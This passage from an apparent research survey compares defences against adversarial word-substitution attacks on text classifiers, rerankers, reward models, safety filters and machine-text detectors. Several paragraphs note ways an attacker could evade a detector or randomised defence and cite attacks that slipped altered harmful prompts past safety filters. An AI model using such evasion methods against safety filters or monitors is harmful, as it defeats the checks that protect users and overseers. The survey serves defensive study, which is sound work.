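|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7 | 8.3 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
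| SIWCon | 60.3 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training | 68.3 | 34.7 | 72.0 | 34.7 | 51.7 | 31.3 |
| Both | 77.3 | 40.0 | 76.3 | 41.7 | 64.7 | 37.3 |

Used alone, Zhan and colleagues' SIWCon did worse than adversarial training in every comparison, though the adversarial training used copies made with the same attack as the test. Adding SIWCon to adversarial training gained 4 to 13 points. Meng and colleagues' contrastive stage added only one or two points under TextFooler, but to a stronger baseline. They made fresh adversarial copies for every batch, while Zhan and colleagues made copies of a tenth of the training texts.

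Removing words at random, without ranking them, raised accuracy on MR to 38.7% under DeepWordBug and 22.3% under TextFooler. Both increases were more than half of SIWCon's. Random character edits did about as well in the CLIP experiments, and random word replacements accounted for much of SCAT's gain. Random copies are therefore worth trying before copies that take more computation to generate.

Part of SIWCon's gain may not be real robustness. SIWCon is designed to weaken the signal that attacks use to rank words, which can mislead a search just as overconfidence does, and Zhan and colleagues tested it only against attacks that rank words. Testing it against a genetic search, which doesn't depend on a ranking, would show how much of the gain is real.

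### Removing the dominant direction

PURE, the method that Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, propose, uses neither pairs nor adversarial copies. It changes the last layer's token vectors before the classifier uses them. Put the vectors of one text in the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $v_1$ be the direction in which they are jointly largest, the first principal component. PURE removes it:

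$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1) v_1^\top$$

If a text had two tokens with vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), $v_1$ would be (1, 0) and the result would be (0, 1) and (0, −1). A parameter-free weighting step then combines the tokens into one vector, and ordinary fine-tuning adapts the network to the change. The reasoning is that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so a more even spread leaves them less to exploit.

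Their comparison has no defence that contrasts clean texts with adversarial copies. The nearest is InfoBERT, which also uses InfoNCE. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 in per cent, with training time relative to ordinary fine-tuning measured on MRPC, was:

| Training | Clean text | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| FreeLB | 92.2 | 10.8 | 36.6 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
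| InfoBERT | 91.9 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 19.0 | 3.8 |
| PURE | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 | 1.2 |

PURE gives the best protection in this table for the least extra training, and lowers clean accuracy by about one point. But some of its protection comes from randomness, because it saves time by estimating the principal component from random projections. With the exact component, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where ordinary fine-tuning gave 2.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable output makes attacks harder to construct. If so, an attacker might recover much of the signal hidden by the randomness by repeating each query and averaging the answers, as with defences that vote.

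The method also helps less on newer, generative models. On SST-2, removing one component raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1% and left it at 16.9% under PWWS. Removing three components gave 13.2% under TextFooler and 21.9% under PWWS. Wang and colleagues did not test any model with more than a billion parameters.

### Detecting altered texts

A defence can also leave the classifier alone and look for signs of tampering. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use the pretrained part of ELECTRA that learned to spot replaced tokens. For each input, the detector:

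1. Scores every token by how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. Masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. Runs the classifier on the original and the masked text.
4. Raises an alarm if its confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

The idea is that a successful attack depends on a few chosen words, so masking them undoes it, while a genuine text can usually lose five tokens without its label changing. In one example, an attack changed the label of a sports item to science and technology, with a confidence of 0.63. After masking, the classifier labelled it sports again, with a confidence of 0.98.

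RTD-Guard caught 96% to 100% of altered texts across three datasets and four word-substitution attacks, with the threshold set so that 10% of clean texts raise a false alarm. It needs no training and no access to the classifier's parameters. Checking 2,444 news items took 35.3 seconds, about four times as long as classifying them.

A 10% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks, the detector would flag about 98 of them and 990 clean texts, so ten in eleven alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but someone still has to decide what happens to a flagged text.

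Zhu and colleagues also used texts from earlier attacks on BERT alone. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose replacement words that ELECTRA rates as natural, or keep changing words after the label flips until masking five words no longer restores the original label. They tested neither such an attack nor a contrastively trained classifier. The two defences could work together, but a more stable classifier would probably change its confidence less after masking, so the detector's threshold would need resetting.

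### Which adversarial training carries over

The choice of training copies affects the result at least as much as the choice of loss. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained three kinds of model against several types of change, then attacked each model in several ways. The models were a BERT-based retriever, which finds passages for a query; a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, which sorts them; and Llama-based reward models, which score a chatbot's answers.

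For the reranker, three attacks edited irrelevant passages until one ranked first. The table gives the average number of edit steps this took, so higher is better. The last column gives how often adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised its score.

| Training | Misspellings and word shuffles | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
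| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 |
| Misspellings and word shuffles | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1 |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3 |

Training on one kind of edit also protected against other kinds. Training the reranker on simple misspellings and shuffled words protected it against language-model swaps slightly better than training on gradient-guided swaps did, and much better than training on perturbed embeddings. None of this helped against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made the reranker a little easier to attack with edits. But training the reward model on inserted text also protected it against language-model swaps, raising the average from 49 steps to 74.

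Tamber and colleagues trained the retriever to give a passage and its paraphrase the same score, and robustness hardly changed. This result is most relevant to training on pairs without negatives. Natural paraphrases may be too easy to match with the original to improve robustness. The retriever's results also show that a contrastive objective alone is not a defence. Its ordinary training already contrasts a relevant passage with seven others, yet attacks using gradient-guided swaps always succeeded, after 16 steps on average.

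Most edit attacks still succeeded after the combined training, since the search could run for 512 steps. The training did slow them down without harming ordinary performance, which rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. For a classifier that faces several kinds of attack, mixing the copies looks more useful than refining the loss on one kind.

### Safety filters, detectors and search in 2025 and 2026

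Classifiers of roughly BERT's size are still useful where speed matters. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared filters for harmful prompts and answers with and without written reasoning. The reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and an encoder with 395 million parameters reached an average F1 of 82.9 with about a hundredth of the computation. People deliberately try to evade such filters. *Poly-Guard* (2025) attacked five leading filters with altered versions of examples that all five had caught, and concluded that filters need training aimed at robustness.

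*UniGuard* (2026) uses a contrastive loss in a safety filter, but its pairs are different views of the same input, not adversarial copies. Removing the loss lowered average F1 by 20.5 points. Removing both the loss and a calibration step lowered it by only 13.0 points, so part of the 20.5-point drop comes from keeping the calibration step without the loss it was meant to be used with.

The most similar recent method is *ROBAD* (2025), which detects malicious users from their sequences of posts. It applies InfoNCE to a user's original sequence and an adversarial version of it, and takes a weighted average of this loss and the classification loss, much as Pan and colleagues do.

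Contrastive pairs can cause a problem in detectors of machine-written text that they don't cause in topic classification. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, added machine paraphrases and a supervised contrastive loss to their detector, and found no improvement over their best configuration. A likely difficulty is that the paraphraser is itself a machine. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that paraphrasing overwrites the traces of authorship. A standard detector's score for separating human from machine text fell from 0.95 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Pulling a human text towards its machine paraphrase would then bring together the two classes that the detector has to separate.

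Cleaning the input did help Mady and colleagues. Replacing lookalike letters and deleting invisible characters before classification raised detection from 11.1% to 97.0% for texts with lookalike letters, and from 1.1% to 97.0% for texts with invisible spaces. Cleaning the training texts too was a mistake, because it turned the attacked examples back into duplicates of the originals, which removed them from training.

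Search engines mainly need to handle ordinary typing errors. *QE-RAG* (2025) uses contrastive learning to train a retriever to match a query and its corrupted version to the same document. The amount of corruption should depend on the query's length. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) notes that one altered token does more harm in a short query, and the average query length in its datasets ranges from 6 to 18 words.

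The evidence for classifiers built on larger language models is indirect. Tamber and colleagues show that adversarial training works on a Llama model with three billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues show that a defence can be much less effective on Qwen2.5 than on BERT. Neither group trained with InfoNCE on clean and adversarial pairs, so the method's gains on BERT are a poor guide to its effect on larger models.

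### Choosing by situation

A separate contrastive stage has its clearest advantage when labels are few but unlabelled text from the same source is plentiful, because ordinary adversarial training can't use that text. If robustness is the aim, the encoder should stay frozen afterwards. If unlabelled text is scarce too, SMART or supervised contrastive learning is the more natural choice, and the aim should be better clean accuracy.

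The contrastive loss suits tasks with fifty or more classes, as in the intent datasets of Pan and colleagues. With two or three classes, it's better to take negatives only from other classes, as CARL does, or to use a divergence loss.

If the type of attack is known, training should use that type directly. For rewording, this means adversarial training on newly generated substitutions, with a contrastive loss as a possible small addition. FTML needs less compute and can replace adversarial training when the attacker's synonyms are predictable. Cleaning the input is the better defence against lookalike letters and invisible characters, while inserted text should be handled by training on examples of it.

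Most of these methods can't be used if the encoder can't be retrained, as when it is behind a paid interface. RTD-Guard still works if the service returns confidence scores, but it raises false alarms. If the service returns vectors, a small network on top can make them more stable. However, Heydari and colleagues designed CDAE, the example described earlier, to handle natural changes that preserve meaning, not to stop attacks.

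When computing power is limited, PURE and FTML are more practical than joint contrastive training, which more than doubles training time. PURE adds about a fifth and FTML less than a tenth. Randomly removing or misspelling words adds little computation beyond training on the extra texts this creates. A team that can run only one experiment should try these random changes, since any adversarial method has to beat them to justify its extra computation.
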